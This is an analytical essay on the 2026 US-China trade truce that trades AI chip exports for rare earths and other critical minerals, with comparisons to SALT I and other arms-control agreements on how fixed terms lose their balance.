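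Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said that Washington had first considered an extension of three to six months and that Beijing had wanted longer. The resulting two-month extension was shorter than either wanted. Finance.ua's *США та Китай продовжили торговельне перемир’я до 2027 року*, relaying Bloomberg, also quotes Wu Xinbo of Fudan University, a former adviser to China's foreign ministry. He said that Beijing could accept two months because the United States could not end its dependence on Chinese rare earths in that time and would return to ask for more magnets.

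Trump expects to end that dependence much sooner than Japan did. In November he said the United States would have all the rare earths it needed in ten months, according to NDTV Profit's *US Chip Curbs Force Xi To Weigh Response Before Trump Summit*. If he believed that in September, he should have wanted a truce of at least ten months, to keep Chinese magnets coming until America no longer needed them. A short truce suggests that Washington cared more about being able to threaten China, perhaps to press for the missing farm purchases.

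At the summit, the two governments agreed on recommendations for lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction, and China agreed to buy American coal. They also set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The United States said that work on rare-earth shortages continued, "with the goal of ensuring shipment levels return to appropriate levels", according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). By then, Washington had announced progress on minerals three times in eleven months but was still asking for the shipments.

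### The chip rule of 16 November

Chinese companies can't easily import the best American chips, but they could rent them in data centres in other countries. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department moved to stop this. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, needs a licence if they know the data centre will give a company headquartered in China more than a set amount of computing power.

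The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", an American measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this to about 750 H100s, which is far too few to train a leading model. Suppliers also need licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company.

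Chinese companies may still rent chips in data centres inside the United States, and the limit does not apply to computing for systems that recommend products or videos. Data centres abroad that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain licences.

The rule could still do China a lot of harm. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) cites an earlier forecast by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented foreign data centres and another 7% from smuggled chips. It also reports that shares in the Chinese model developers MiniMax and Z.AI fell by more than 6% in response to the rule, while those of the chipmaker SMIC rose by as much as 9%. Investors apparently expected the rule to hurt China's AI companies now and to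 bring more orders to its chip factories.

The same Bloomberg report describes a tacit understanding behind the truce, in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions and China kept critical minerals flowing. Neither government had published such terms, so they could disagree about whether the rule broke them. Washington says the rule closed a loophole in existing controls. China's foreign ministry said it went against the consensus between the two sides, and its commerce ministry promised countermeasures "if the US persists", according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*.

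### Shenzhen and the minerals deadline

Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any other foreign leader. In talks on 19 November, beside a summit of Asia-Pacific economies, the two sides promised to draw up an "action plan" for stable relations but did not set a date for the $30 billion tariff cuts. Chips did not come up in Trump's opening remarks or in China's account, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

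Trump told Fox News that he would allow the sale of Blackwell chips to China "in two years or three years", because Nvidia would have something better by then. The Straits Times' *Trump suggests US can sell Blackwell chips to China in future* notes that his term ends in January 2029, so the later of those dates would fall under another president. Within days Trump again said that he wanted to keep Blackwell out of China and would accept sales of older chips.

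China's suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports was due to end on 27 November, and the ban would have resumed if Beijing had done nothing. On 24 November, eight days after the chip rule, Beijing extended the suspension to 27 January 2027. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told VOA that this only paused the restrictions aimed at the United States. Exporters still need licences, and China still bans sales to American military users.

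Beijing's reaction was much milder than in October 2025, when it answered a comparable American rule with sweeping new controls. The day before it acted, Trump had helped secure Huang's return to Nvidia after a brief resignation, and Beijing may have taken this as a sign that he would soften the policy himself. Beijing also lost little by waiting, because several deadlines fall close together in the new year.

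| Date | What is due |
|---|---|
| 14–15 December 2026 | Trump and Xi meet at the G20 summit in Miami |
| 10 January 2027 | Tariff relief and China's pause on its October 2025 rare-earth controls end |
| 19 January 2027 | Public comments on the chip rule close |
| 27 January 2027 | China's suspension of the gallium, germanium and antimony ban ends |
| About 17 February 2027 | Data centres already serving Chinese companies must have licences |

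Beijing can therefore decide about rare earths and gallium before the chip rule takes full effect on existing data centres. The rule has already had some effect, as South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers have suspended certain shipments to Chinese customers, according to BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute*.

The calm ended on 25 November, when Washington announced plans for new tariffs on major trading partners, including 20% on China, over excess manufacturing capacity. China's commerce ministry reserved the right to respond. The Miami summit will be the two presidents' fourth meeting of 2026, less than four weeks before the truce expires.

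### Was Washington selling a fading lead?

Trump describes AI chips as goods that quickly lose value. He called the H20 obsolete and the H200 "semi-obsolete", and said in Shenzhen that Blackwell would be obsolete in another year. He allowed sales of the H20 and H200 to China, which could suggest that Washington is trying to profit from its lead while the lead still has value.

The order of events doesn't fit a strategy of getting the best price for a fading asset, which would mean selling early, while buyers are desperate for it. Trump has approved each chip only after Nvidia had something better, and he refuses to sell the one that Chinese companies want most. He also seems to think the lead is secure, which would give him no reason to hurry. The Free Press Journal's *'We Want To Protect Our Geniuses'* quotes him in late November as saying that Blackwell put the United States "10 years ahead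 of anybody."

American policy is easier to explain as an attempt to keep the lead while earning something from chips that no longer add much to it. Whether this is good bargaining depends on how one measures a chip's age. Trump compares Blackwell with Nvidia's next products, but Blackwell's bargaining value depends on what Chinese buyers could get without it. Huawei expects to have a chip close to the first Blackwells in late 2028, two years after Trump's remark.

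By then, a licence to sell Blackwells would probably get much less from Beijing than it would today, though still something, since Huawei is unlikely to make enough chips to meet Chinese demand. But Beijing can't rely on an offer that a later president would have to honour, and Congress may block the sales first. The AI Overwatch Act, a bipartisan Senate bill, would bar Blackwell sales to China for at least 18 months. Its sponsors have got it into the final negotiations over the annual defence bill, which usually passes in December.

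### Was Beijing buying time?

CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) interprets Xi's conduct in May as an effort to extend the truce and gain "more time and strategic space". Later events support this interpretation. Beijing wanted a longer extension than Washington did, and it allowed exports of the minerals after a rule threatened a large part of its computing power. Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong told Bloomberg that China's priority is to end its reliance on the United States within two or three years.

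In the simple model of waiting, a side that expects to grow stronger prefers short agreements so that it can soon ask for more. Beijing wanted a long truce, but this truce did not fix anyone's share of chips or AI capability. It held back American tariffs and new controls while Chinese companies kept building factories, and a country that expects to catch up would want such a pause to last as long as possible.

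There are two reasons for caution. First, CSIS also mentions China's economic troubles, and a government worried about exports would want relief from tariffs even if it had no plans for AI chips. Second, Beijing may have had no better option. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told Bloomberg that restoring the rare-earth controls would destroy the truce. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, she advises Beijing to negotiate "night and day" with the friendlier members of Trump's team.

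The chip rule will help distinguish between these explanations. If Washington enforces it strictly, Chinese AI developers will lose ground during the truce and Beijing will gain less by holding back. If Beijing was mainly buying time for AI, it should then become more willing to use its minerals as leverage in January or February. If it extends the suspension again anyway, fear of tariffs is the better explanation.

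### How much domestic politics explains

The timing of the chip rule had little to do with any calculation about China's growth. The Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* describes how Bessent pushed for the rule for months against Lutnick, whose department oversees chip policy. Bessent won days after Huang resigned over his relationship with a former executive of a Singapore company under scrutiny for suspected chip smuggling. The rule was issued hours before Trump left for Asia. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, although Commerce issued it.

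Chen Hong of East China Normal University blamed domestic pressure and "departmental power struggles" in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. This view may have helped keep the response mild, because Beijing had less reason to punish a president it saw as a check on his own officials.

American politics also gives Beijing a reason to hurry. Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, and the new Congress meets in January. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects them to push for strict export controls and told CNA that time to preserve the détente was running out. Guo Shan, a partner at Hutong Research, said that Trump is now less able to deliver what he promised. Beijing may expect to have better chips in 2028 but doubt that the American government will be as willing to deal then.

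Politics explains the timing of the bargaining better than its terms. The tariff ruling, the midterm elections and the Nvidia scandal all changed when each side acted, but throughout, Washington kept Blackwell chips out of China and Beijing kept its power to license minerals. Each government paused measures it could restore in a day and kept the advantages it valued most, as one would expect when neither trusts the other to keep a bargain.

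### AI safety on a separate track

American officials say export controls are not up for negotiation in the talks about AI risks. This keeps the two subjects apart on the agenda, but the same people handle both. Bessent, who pushed for the chip rule, also leads the AI talks with Vice Premier He Lifeng, his counterpart on trade. Their agenda in Shenzhen included safety protocols, standards for testing advanced models and a direct line for emergencies. The Los Angeles Times reported before the meeting that their earlier talks had produced few tangible results.

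Keeping the subjects apart has protected the safety talks, but only a little. Three days after the chip rule came out, China still promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the summit. But Guo thinks the Nvidia scandal has reduced the chance of serious safety talks, because Beijing sees a fight inside the American government and does not know whom to deal with. Trump also told the Asia-Pacific leaders that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, then told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules.

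Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security expects Chinese officials to bring up export controls whatever Washington says, because the controls are the main obstacle to China's progress in AI. So far Washington has obtained supplies of magnets, Chinese purchases of soybeans and a share of Nvidia's revenue in return for restraint on chips and tariffs. It has not publicly asked for limits on how Chinese companies develop AI, and Beijing has little reason to offer them in talks that exclude looser export controls, which it wants most in return.

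## How a deal priced on today's strengths loses its balance

Suppose that Washington and Beijing replaced their short truces with a long-term agreement. The United States would let Chinese companies buy 1 million H100-equivalents of computing power a year, and China would maintain steady supplies of rare earths, gallium and other critical minerals. The terms of this hypothetical agreement resemble what the two governments have traded since 2025. Each side's concession is fixed, so we can follow how its value changes.

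### Chips for minerals

In the first year, the chips would be worth a great deal to China. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at 880,000 H100-equivalents, so American sales would add 114% to it. Those sales would use only about 4% of Nvidia's output that year.

| Company and year | Output (H100-equivalents) | 1 million as a share of that output |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei, 2026 | 880,000 | 114% |
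| Huawei, 2030, optimistic case | 12–18 million | 6–8% |
| Nvidia, 2026 | 23 million | 4% |
| Nvidia, 2028 | Nearly 100 million | 1% |

To add 114% to Huawei's output again in 2030, the United States would have to sell 14 to 20 million H100-equivalents, up to a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

AI ability rises with multiples of computing power, so doublings measure the chips' effect on Chinese AI better than percentages do. The sales would give China slightly more than one doubling of Huawei's output in 2026 and about a tenth of a doubling in the optimistic case for 2030. By then the concession would have lost around 90% of its value. The loss would be slower if we counted all the chips China owns or rents, because chips bought in earlier years keep working for a while.

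The sales would also take a smaller share of Nvidia's output each year. A Chinese negotiator could complain that Washington was giving up less over time and that the chips mattered less. An American negotiator could reply that Washington was delivering the 1 million H100-equivalents a year it had promised.

China's concession can lose value too. The United States needs steady supplies of gallium and rare earths from China only to the extent that it can't get them elsewhere, so every new refinery outside China makes the concession worth less. Nobody knows how quickly the United States can replace Chinese supplies. Trump has said ten months for rare earths, but Japan had only partly replaced its Chinese supplies after more than a decade.

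The next table gives each concession a value of 100 at signing and shows what might be left in 2030. The chip values come from counting doublings. The mineral values are assumptions, 70 if the United States replaces Chinese supplies slowly and 20 if quickly.

| Chinese chipmaking | American mineral supply | Value of the chips to China | Value of the minerals to the US | Who would complain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
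| Grows fast | Slow to replace | 7–11 | 70 | China |
| Stalls | Quick to replace | 91 | 20 | United States |
| Stalls | Slow to replace | 91 | 70 | Probably neither |
| Grows fast | Quick to replace | 7–11 | 20 | Either, but leaving would cost both little |

In the last row, the agreement stays roughly balanced because both concessions have lost most of their value. It would be easy to break, since neither side would lose much if it ended.

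Chinese chipmaking could quite plausibly stall. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei would make just under 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028. It could also make chips that use slower memory, but its published plans through 2029 don't include any new ones. If Huawei's output stayed near 1 million until 2030, the American sales would still double it. An agreement written to allow for the optimistic forecast would then have given China far more chips than the original balance required.

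Even in that case, the two sides could disagree about whether the agreement was still balanced, because each could choose the measure that suited it. Epoch estimates that, measured by memory speed, Huawei's output of chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory will rise from the equivalent of 300,000 H100s in 2026 to 2.8 million in 2028. If the United States sold a million actual H100s, they would add about 100% to Huawei's 2028 output in arithmetic but only 36% in memory speed.

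### The unequal totals of SALT I

The best-documented precedent is SALT I, the product of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union. In May 1972 President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed a treaty limiting defences against missiles and a five-year *Interim Agreement* on the missiles themselves. The *Interim Agreement* limited the number of launchers, meaning underground silos on land and launch tubes on submarines, and allowed the Soviet Union more of both.

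| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Silos on land | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers at signing | 656 | 740 |
| Submarine launchers allowed | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines allowed | 44 | 62 |

The submarine figures come from a protocol to the agreement. The agreement itself sets no totals for silos and only bans starting new ones after 1 July 1972, so the silo counts come from the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. Either country could build up to its submarine limit only by scrapping an older launcher for each new one, which kept the totals at about 1,710 American launchers and 2,350 Soviet ones. For the United States, building up to the limit meant giving up 54 old land-based missiles, according to a treaty history on the Aerospace Corporation's website (2021).

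Nixon accepted 640 fewer launchers because the United States was ahead in weapons the agreement didn't count. The encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties* lists two of them, long-range bombers and the shorter-range nuclear aircraft that the United States kept within reach of Soviet territory. The third was the MIRV (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle), which the United States had already begun deploying and the Soviet Union didn't have. A missile with MIRVs carries several warheads and can send each to a different target, so a country with fewer missiles can still threaten more places.

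The *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), which a military history website attributes to the office of Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, set out the administration's case. MIRVs would raise the total number of warheads on the main type of American land-based missile from about 1,100 to 2,100. The United States had about 450 B-52 bombers to the Soviet Union's 190 heavy bombers.

The two governments agreed on the numbers but not on why they were fair. Vladimir Semenov, the chief Soviet negotiator, argued that America's allies also had missile submarines and that American submarines could use bases closer to their targets. His delegation stated that the higher Soviet limit "only partially compensates" for this. He added that if America's allies built more submarines, the Soviet Union would have the right to build more too. The American negotiator, Gerard Smith, rejected the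 argument in writing, and Semenov repeated it on the day of the signing.

The agreement capped the launchers in which the Soviet Union led but did not limit MIRVs, where the United States led. According to the briefing notes, the United States had proposed banning the testing and deployment of MIRVs, which it could check from a distance. The Soviet Union wanted to ban their production and deployment, but would not accept the inspections a production ban required. The American proposal would also have kept the Soviet Union from testing a technology it hadn't mastered, which may be why Moscow refused. The historian Stephan Kieninger, in *Diverting the Arms Race*, calls the American handling of the issue a "MIRV Mistake".

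Kissinger's office listed the criticisms it expected of the deal, including that the Soviet Union could catch up in MIRVs while the United States could not catch up in launchers.

### The Jackson Amendment

American complaints about fairness began before the offset had shrunk. Henry Jackson, a Democratic senator who distrusted the Soviet Union, proposed an amendment to the resolution approving the agreement. It asked the president to make sure that no future treaty set lower limits on long-range nuclear forces for Americans than for Soviets. The Senate passed it by 56 votes to 35 in September 1972, according to *The Jackson Amendment* (2009), by the arms control expert Michael Krepon on Arms Control Wonk.

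According to a newspaper editorial reprinted in the Congressional Record (1972), the administration backed Jackson's proposal to win over critics of SALT I. The final U.S. Congress (1972) resolution also endorsed a passage from a joint declaration by Nixon and Brezhnev that called for relations based on "the principle of equality".

Equality was hard to oppose, partly because Jackson didn't settle on one meaning. According to statements Krepon collected from the debate, Jackson asked for equal numbers of land-based and submarine missiles on 3 August 1972. On 11 August he wanted equal numbers of launchers, taking account of throw-weight, the weight a missile can carry to its target. By 7 September he was including long-range bombers.

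These definitions give different results. If only missiles are counted, the United States was about 640 launchers behind. Adding the bombers in the briefing notes cuts the gap to about 380. The United States was well ahead in warheads, and the Soviet Union was ahead in throw-weight because its missiles were larger. Krepon writes that Jackson gave far more weight to the Soviet potential in land-based missiles than to American strengths in submarines and bombers. No treaty count could have settled that, because it was a judgement about which weapons mattered.

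Senators also had competing forecasts. Hubert Humphrey told the Senate that one press projection gave the United States a clear advantage over the five years of the agreement, while testimony by Admiral Moorer, the country's most senior military officer, suggested the two arsenals would be nearly equal (Congressional Record, 1972). Humphrey thought American forces would be sufficient either way.

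### Soviet MIRVs and the Vladivostok ceilings

Western governments expected the Soviet Union to acquire MIRVs. A 1973 NATO paper found no conclusive evidence that the Soviets had any in service, but predicted that they would develop and deploy them. The first Soviet MIRVs entered service the next year.

Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, reconstructs the build-up from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a Soviet official who worked on the defence industry. Multiplying the number of missiles of each type in his table by the warheads each carried gives the following warhead totals for land-based missiles.

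| Year | Soviet land-based missiles with MIRVs | Warheads on them |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10 | 80 |
| 1975 | 86 | about 530 |
| 1976 | 204 | about 1,270 |
| 1977 | 332 | about 2,070 |
| 1978 | 426 | about 2,650 |

The Interim Agreement was due to expire in October 1977. By that year the Soviet Union had almost as many MIRV warheads on land as the United States had land-based warheads of all kinds (roughly 2,200), and it had not exceeded its limit on silos. The United States still had more strategic warheads in total because it had so many on submarines and bombers. The American offset had therefore shrunk a great deal but had not disappeared.

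Soviet missiles were also getting bigger. Air & Space Forces Magazine described tests of four new types, two of which had three to five times the throw-weight of the missile they were to replace. If the Soviet Union deployed all the heavier missiles, the total throw-weight of its land-based force would rise from 6–7 million pounds to 10–12 million.

The agreement had not prevented this. It barred converting silos for light missiles into silos for heavy ones, but the two sides had never agreed on what a heavy missile was. The American delegation announced its own definition on the day of the signing and said it expected Moscow to take it into account.

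By then the two governments were negotiating a replacement. The approaching expiry date had led both to press for a broader and more lasting accord, according to the Ford Library, the archive of President Gerald Ford. Ford met Brezhnev near the Soviet port of Vladivostok in November 1974 and announced a ceiling of 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers for each side, according to his remarks in the same archive. Up to 1,320 of the missiles could have MIRVs.

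The new ceilings met Jackson's demand for equal numbers. By 1972 counts, the Soviet Union had about 2,540 launchers and bombers and would have to cut about 140, while the United States had about 2,160 and could add 240. But the Soviet Union also gained, because it had only ten missiles with MIRVs in 1974 and could now build up to the same limit as the United States. The American lead in MIRVs had been an unwritten offset for larger Soviet numbers, and the Vladivostok terms made no allowance for either.

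The ceilings left out throw-weight, and some weapons didn't fit the existing categories. In 1975 the talks stalled over how to count cruise missiles, which fly like small pilotless aircraft, and over whether the Soviet Union's new Backfire bomber was a heavy bomber, according to the Aerospace Corporation (2021). The two governments did not sign SALT II until 1979, and the US Senate never approved it. Krepon notes that Jackson thought the treaty fell far short of his standard, despite its equal ceilings.

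### The window of vulnerability

By then, Washington worried more that the Soviet Union could destroy American missiles in their silos. Analysts estimated that about 210 of the Soviet Union's 1,400 missiles might soon be able to destroy around 90% of America's land-based missiles. The United States would not have new missiles until the mid-to-late 1980s. Critics called the years until then a "window of vulnerability", in which Moscow might attack or, more plausibly, press its demands harder around the world.

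The critics were concerned with bargaining as much as war. In the terms used for the chip trade, they believed that the American disagreement point had fallen and that Soviet leaders would soon know it. Podvig quotes the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, who thought the Soviet programme might give Moscow "peacetime and crisis leverage over the United States".

The calculation depended on the accuracy of Soviet missiles. American intelligence estimated that half of the warheads on the improved missiles Moscow began testing in 1977 would land within 220–280 metres of their target. The figure in Soviet test records was about 400 metres, and Soviet planners used 350–400. A silo is a small, hardened target, so the larger error greatly reduces the chance of destroying it. Podvig calculates that it took the Soviet force until 1991 to reach the capability that American intelligence had credited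 it with in 1981.

Other American estimates overstated the Soviet threat too. The highest 1974 projection was 14,000 warheads on Soviet land-based missiles by the mid-1980s, whereas Soviet plans called for 6,200–6,500. In 1978 intelligence analysts expected at most about 17 of 1,000 American silos to survive a Soviet first strike in 1988. Podvig concludes that the window of vulnerability did not exist. His evidence comes mainly from one official's papers, but they include test results and silo counts that Soviet officials had no reason to falsify for foreign readers.

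An attack on the silos would also have left the rest of the American arsenal intact. Podvig cites a 1980 American intelligence estimate that the submarines and bombers could destroy more than 70% of Soviet economic value by themselves. A presidential commission reported in 1983 that a disarming Soviet attack was virtually impossible.

American negotiators believed the worse figures at the time. General Rowny, who represented the US military in the SALT II talks, recalled that American officials at first did not worry about the number of Soviet warheads because American missiles were more accurate. He opposed SALT II because he believed the Soviet Union had since caught up in accuracy, which made its larger numbers matter very much. His reasoning was sound, but on Podvig's evidence the United States still had most of its lead in accuracy. The other American offset, the lead in MIRVs, was fading.

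Njolstad lists insecurity about real or anticipated Soviet gains as one of three main reasons why advocates of American superiority regained influence from the mid-1970s. The others were a conservative turn in American society and new technology for missile defence and military communications.

### The case for a stopgap

Nixon's officials had a good defence of SALT I, because they never meant it to last. The State Department (1972) described the Interim Agreement to the president as "limited in scope and time". The agreement ran for five years, and both governments promised to keep negotiating.

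They also argued that critics were using the wrong comparison. The briefing notes estimate that the Soviet Union was building eight or nine missile submarines a year and could have 80 to 85 by 1977, with more than 1,000 launchers. Under the agreement it could have at most 62 submarines and 950 launchers, and had to scrap old launchers as it added new ones. If the projection was right, and Moscow would have kept its old silos without the agreement, the agreement left it with at least 260 fewer launchers. The United States did not have to give up any missile programme it was planning to carry out before 1977.

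A critique published by the National Institute for Public Policy (2022) objects that this argument compares the agreement with a presumed future and deliberately ignores the levels at the start of the talks. A government deciding whether to sign should compare the agreement with having none, since that is its alternative. But the projection came from officials who were defending the agreement, and a high forecast of Soviet building made any cap look like a success. Podvig finds that internal factors limited the Soviet missile force and that arms control may not have. If he is right, the cap on silos prevented less Soviet building than Nixon's officials claimed.

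The five-year term was also more deliberate than the critics acknowledged. It covered a period in which the United States had little to add to its forces, and was meant to end as its position improved. Kissinger's office expected a new American submarine, a longer-range submarine missile and perhaps a new bomber to be ready at about the time the agreement ended, and thought the Soviet Union would then be more interested in negotiating.

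This plan worked only in part. The equal ceilings of 1974 were better for Washington than the 1972 limits. But SALT II wasn't ready when the 1972 limits expired in 1977, and both governments said they would keep observing them while they negotiated. A stopgap protects the parties against drift only if they replace it on time. The lack of a limit on MIRVs was a more lasting problem, because missiles the Soviet Union deployed in those five years stayed in service long after the agreement expired.

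### Real imbalance and perceived unfairness

An agreement becomes unbalanced when one side's gain from it shrinks much more than the other's, which can happen even if both sides keep to the terms. In the simple model of waiting, the United States and China split 100 points 65 to 35, and each gains 15 by signing. If the terms stay the same while the disagreement points move to 40 and 30, the United States gains 25 from the agreement and China only 5.

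Despite that imbalance, China would lose 5 points by leaving. It has reason to ask for the 45 points that a new agreement would bring, but no reason to leave unless it expects to get more than 35 alone. If Beijing wrongly believed that it could get 40 alone, it would leave an agreement that still benefited both countries. China would fall from 35 points to 30, and the United States from 65 to 40.

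After SALT I, Americans complained about both real and misjudged changes in the nuclear balance. The Soviet Union did overcome the American lead in land-based MIRVs while keeping its larger number of launchers. But the fear that it could destroy American missile silos rested on bad estimates, and that fear did more than the real change to discredit SALT II. Senator Henry Jackson's complaint in 1972 was about neither kind of change. He and the administration had the same figures, but he gave Soviet land-based missiles far more weight than American submarines and bombers.

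Such disputes could easily arise over chips and minerals. If Washington believed the highest estimates of Huawei's output, it might think China no longer needed American chips and expect Beijing to cut off minerals. If Beijing believed Trump's forecast about rare earths, it might expect Washington to stop the chip sales in less than a year. Either government could start preparing to leave an agreement that was still in balance.

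Voters and legislators also judge a deal by what they can count most easily. American senators could compare 1,710 launchers with 2,350 far more easily than they could weigh bombers against throw-weight. Members of Congress would see a million H100-equivalents going to China every year and nothing equally visible coming back, because routine mineral deliveries don't make news. They could therefore think an agreement was unfair to the United States even while it was becoming unfair to China.

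### How the losing side responds

A government that thinks an agreement has turned against it can renegotiate, build around the limits, cheat or leave.

Renegotiating works best for a side that could hurt the other by walking out. After three years in the model, China would lose 5 points by leaving and the United States would lose 25, so Beijing could credibly ask for better terms. Washington had a similar chance in the 1970s, because Moscow wanted a lasting agreement too. The side that gains as the balance shifts has a reason to delay the talks, but a fixed end date limits how long it can do so.

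Both superpowers worked around the limits of SALT I. The Interim Agreement allowed them to modernise their missiles, so the Soviet Union put bigger missiles with more warheads into existing silos, and the United States added MIRVs and developed new submarines and bombers. The chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff at the time later said, in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *The United States and SALT* (1979), that the imbalance had deeply concerned him. He supported the agreement because Nixon had promised to modernise American forces with new weapons outside it.

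In the chip trade, Washington could meet its quota with chips that do a lot of arithmetic but have little memory. These would count fully in H100-equivalents but be much less useful. Beijing could ship all the gallium it had promised while restricting transformers or batteries. Either side could take back some of what it had given without breaking the terms.

How easily one side can cheat depends on what the other can see. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union checked each other's launchers with their own satellites and other technical means, which is one reason their agreement counted silos and submarines instead of warheads. Deliveries are easier to check than warheads, since the buyer knows how many chips or tonnes of gallium arrived. It is harder to tell whether a late shipment is cheating. For much of 2026, American officials complained of mineral shortages while Chinese officials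 went on issuing licences. Chinese companies could also smuggle in chips beyond the quota.

SALT I let either side withdraw with six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk. The United States also warned that failing to reach a fuller agreement within five years could be grounds for leaving the treaty on missile defences. It did not act on that warning in 1977, and the SALT limits ended later. In 1986 President Reagan, who had accused Moscow of violations, announced that the United States would base its forces on the Soviet threat and not on SALT standards, according to the Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*.

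If either country left a chips-for-minerals agreement, its losses would depend on how much it still had of what it had bought. Chips keep working for several years after delivery, so after five years of trade China could still be using many of the 5 million H100-equivalents it had bought. American manufacturers would have used up most of their minerals unless the government had paid to build a stockpile. With a growing supply of its own chips, China would then lose little by leaving, while the United States could run short of magnets within months.

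## Terms that adjust as the balance shifts

Landlords and tenants who expect rents to change can sign for a year at a time, review the rent on set dates or tie it to a price index. Governments can use similar devices, and the naval powers of the 1920s and 1930s tried most of those available. Governments also have to bargain over which device to use, because each one helps a different side as the balance shifts.

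### Expiry and review

A short-term agreement lapses unless both sides renew it, so the side that is growing stronger can ask for more at each renewal. In the simple model of waiting, the American share falls from 65 points to 55 over three years. Suppose the agreement brings 100 points a year. If the American share stays fixed at 65, the United States collects 260 points in four annual payments. If the two sides renegotiate every year and the balance shifts in equal steps, it collects 240, and China gains the other 20.

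The declining side may accept short terms anyway, because it loses less if its rival cheats and because short agreements are easier to reach. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, explains the second reason with a model in which two governments must choose between two agreements before they can start cooperating. Each prefers a different one, though both would rather have either than none. Neither gets the benefits until one gives way.

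Fearon accepts the common view that a long future makes an agreement easier to keep, but finds that it can also make one harder to reach. If the terms will bind for decades, even slightly better terms add up to a large gain, and another year without an agreement is a small loss by comparison, so each side holds out longer.

Fearon scores each agreement from 0 to 1 by its yearly value to one government, and the other government gets the remainder. Call the two scores x and y, with x the higher. Call the yearly costs of having no agreement c₁ and c₂, and the rate at which both governments discount the future r. If they don't settle at once, the average wait in years is

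(x − y) ÷ (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]).

In one of Fearon's examples, x is 1, y is 0 and each government's cost is 5, so winning the dispute is worth 20% more than giving way. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the average wait is one year. The same formula gives two years at 5% and five years at 2%.

The logic also applies to agreements of limited length. The two sides settle sooner when the gains from cooperation will end sooner. A one-year arrangement on chip licences should therefore be easier to sign than a ten-year one. This fits the run of short truces since 2025, although Beijing wanted the latest one to last longer. The result depends on the two sides having only two possible agreements to choose from. When governments can also settle on something in between, some bargaining models predict long delays and others predict quick agreement.

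Short terms give each side less reason to comply, because cheating puts less future cooperation at risk. The agreement may also expire before its replacement is ready, as SALT I did. Companies find it hard to plan around one-year terms. A Chinese laboratory would hesitate to build its software around chips that it might not be able to buy the next year.

A scheduled review obliges the parties to meet, but the old terms usually stay in force if they can't agree on new ones. That favours whichever side gains from the old terms, normally the declining one. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, between the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy, let any party call a conference if changed circumstances affected its naval security. It also required the United States to arrange one after eight years to consider new technology (Foreign Relations of the United States, *Conference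 on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922).

No party had to concede anything at these review conferences. A party that wanted more than discussion could end the treaty for everyone by giving two years' notice, though not before the end of 1936. The notice clause therefore gave a dissatisfied government more leverage than the conferences did.

Negotiators of an agreement on chips and minerals would have to decide what happens if a review of the terms ends without agreement. If deliveries continued unchanged, the side that gained from the old terms could stall, and if deliveries stopped, the side that needed them less could stall. The agreement could instead cut both sides' deliveries by a quarter each year until they agreed, so that stalling hurt both, though it would hurt a side less if it had found other suppliers.

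### Tying chip sales to a measured quantity

An indexed term is a limit or concession that changes by a stated rule when a measured quantity changes. Instead of selling China a fixed one million H100-equivalents a year, the United States could sell an amount that depends on Huawei's or Nvidia's output. The table applies several such rules to the forecasts for Huawei, in millions of H100-equivalents.

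| Rule for American sales | 2026 | 2030, Huawei grows fast | 2030, Huawei stalls | False report that would help Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed amount | 1 | 1 | 1 | None |
| Equal to Huawei's output | 0.9 | 12–18 | 1 | Huawei makes more than it does |
| Enough to bring Huawei's output up to 2 million | 1.1 | 0 | 1 | Huawei makes less than it does |
| 4% of Nvidia's output | 0.9 | 4 | 4 | None, unless it can dispute Nvidia's figures |

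The last row assumes that Nvidia makes 100 million H100-equivalents in 2030, about what Epoch AI expects for 2028.

If American chip sales to China equalled Huawei's output, they would always double China's supply of new chips. This rule would favour China as its industry grew, since the American concession would keep its value while the United States gave up a rising share of Nvidia's output. It would also reward China for speeding up the change the rule was meant to adjust for, because every chip Huawei made would give Chinese companies the right to buy another from America. That amounts to a subsidy for Huawei.

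Beijing could exploit this rule without lying, because Huawei could raise its count with chips that have fast arithmetic and little memory. Washington would gain by underestimating Huawei's output, and outside estimates vary enough that it could pick a low one.

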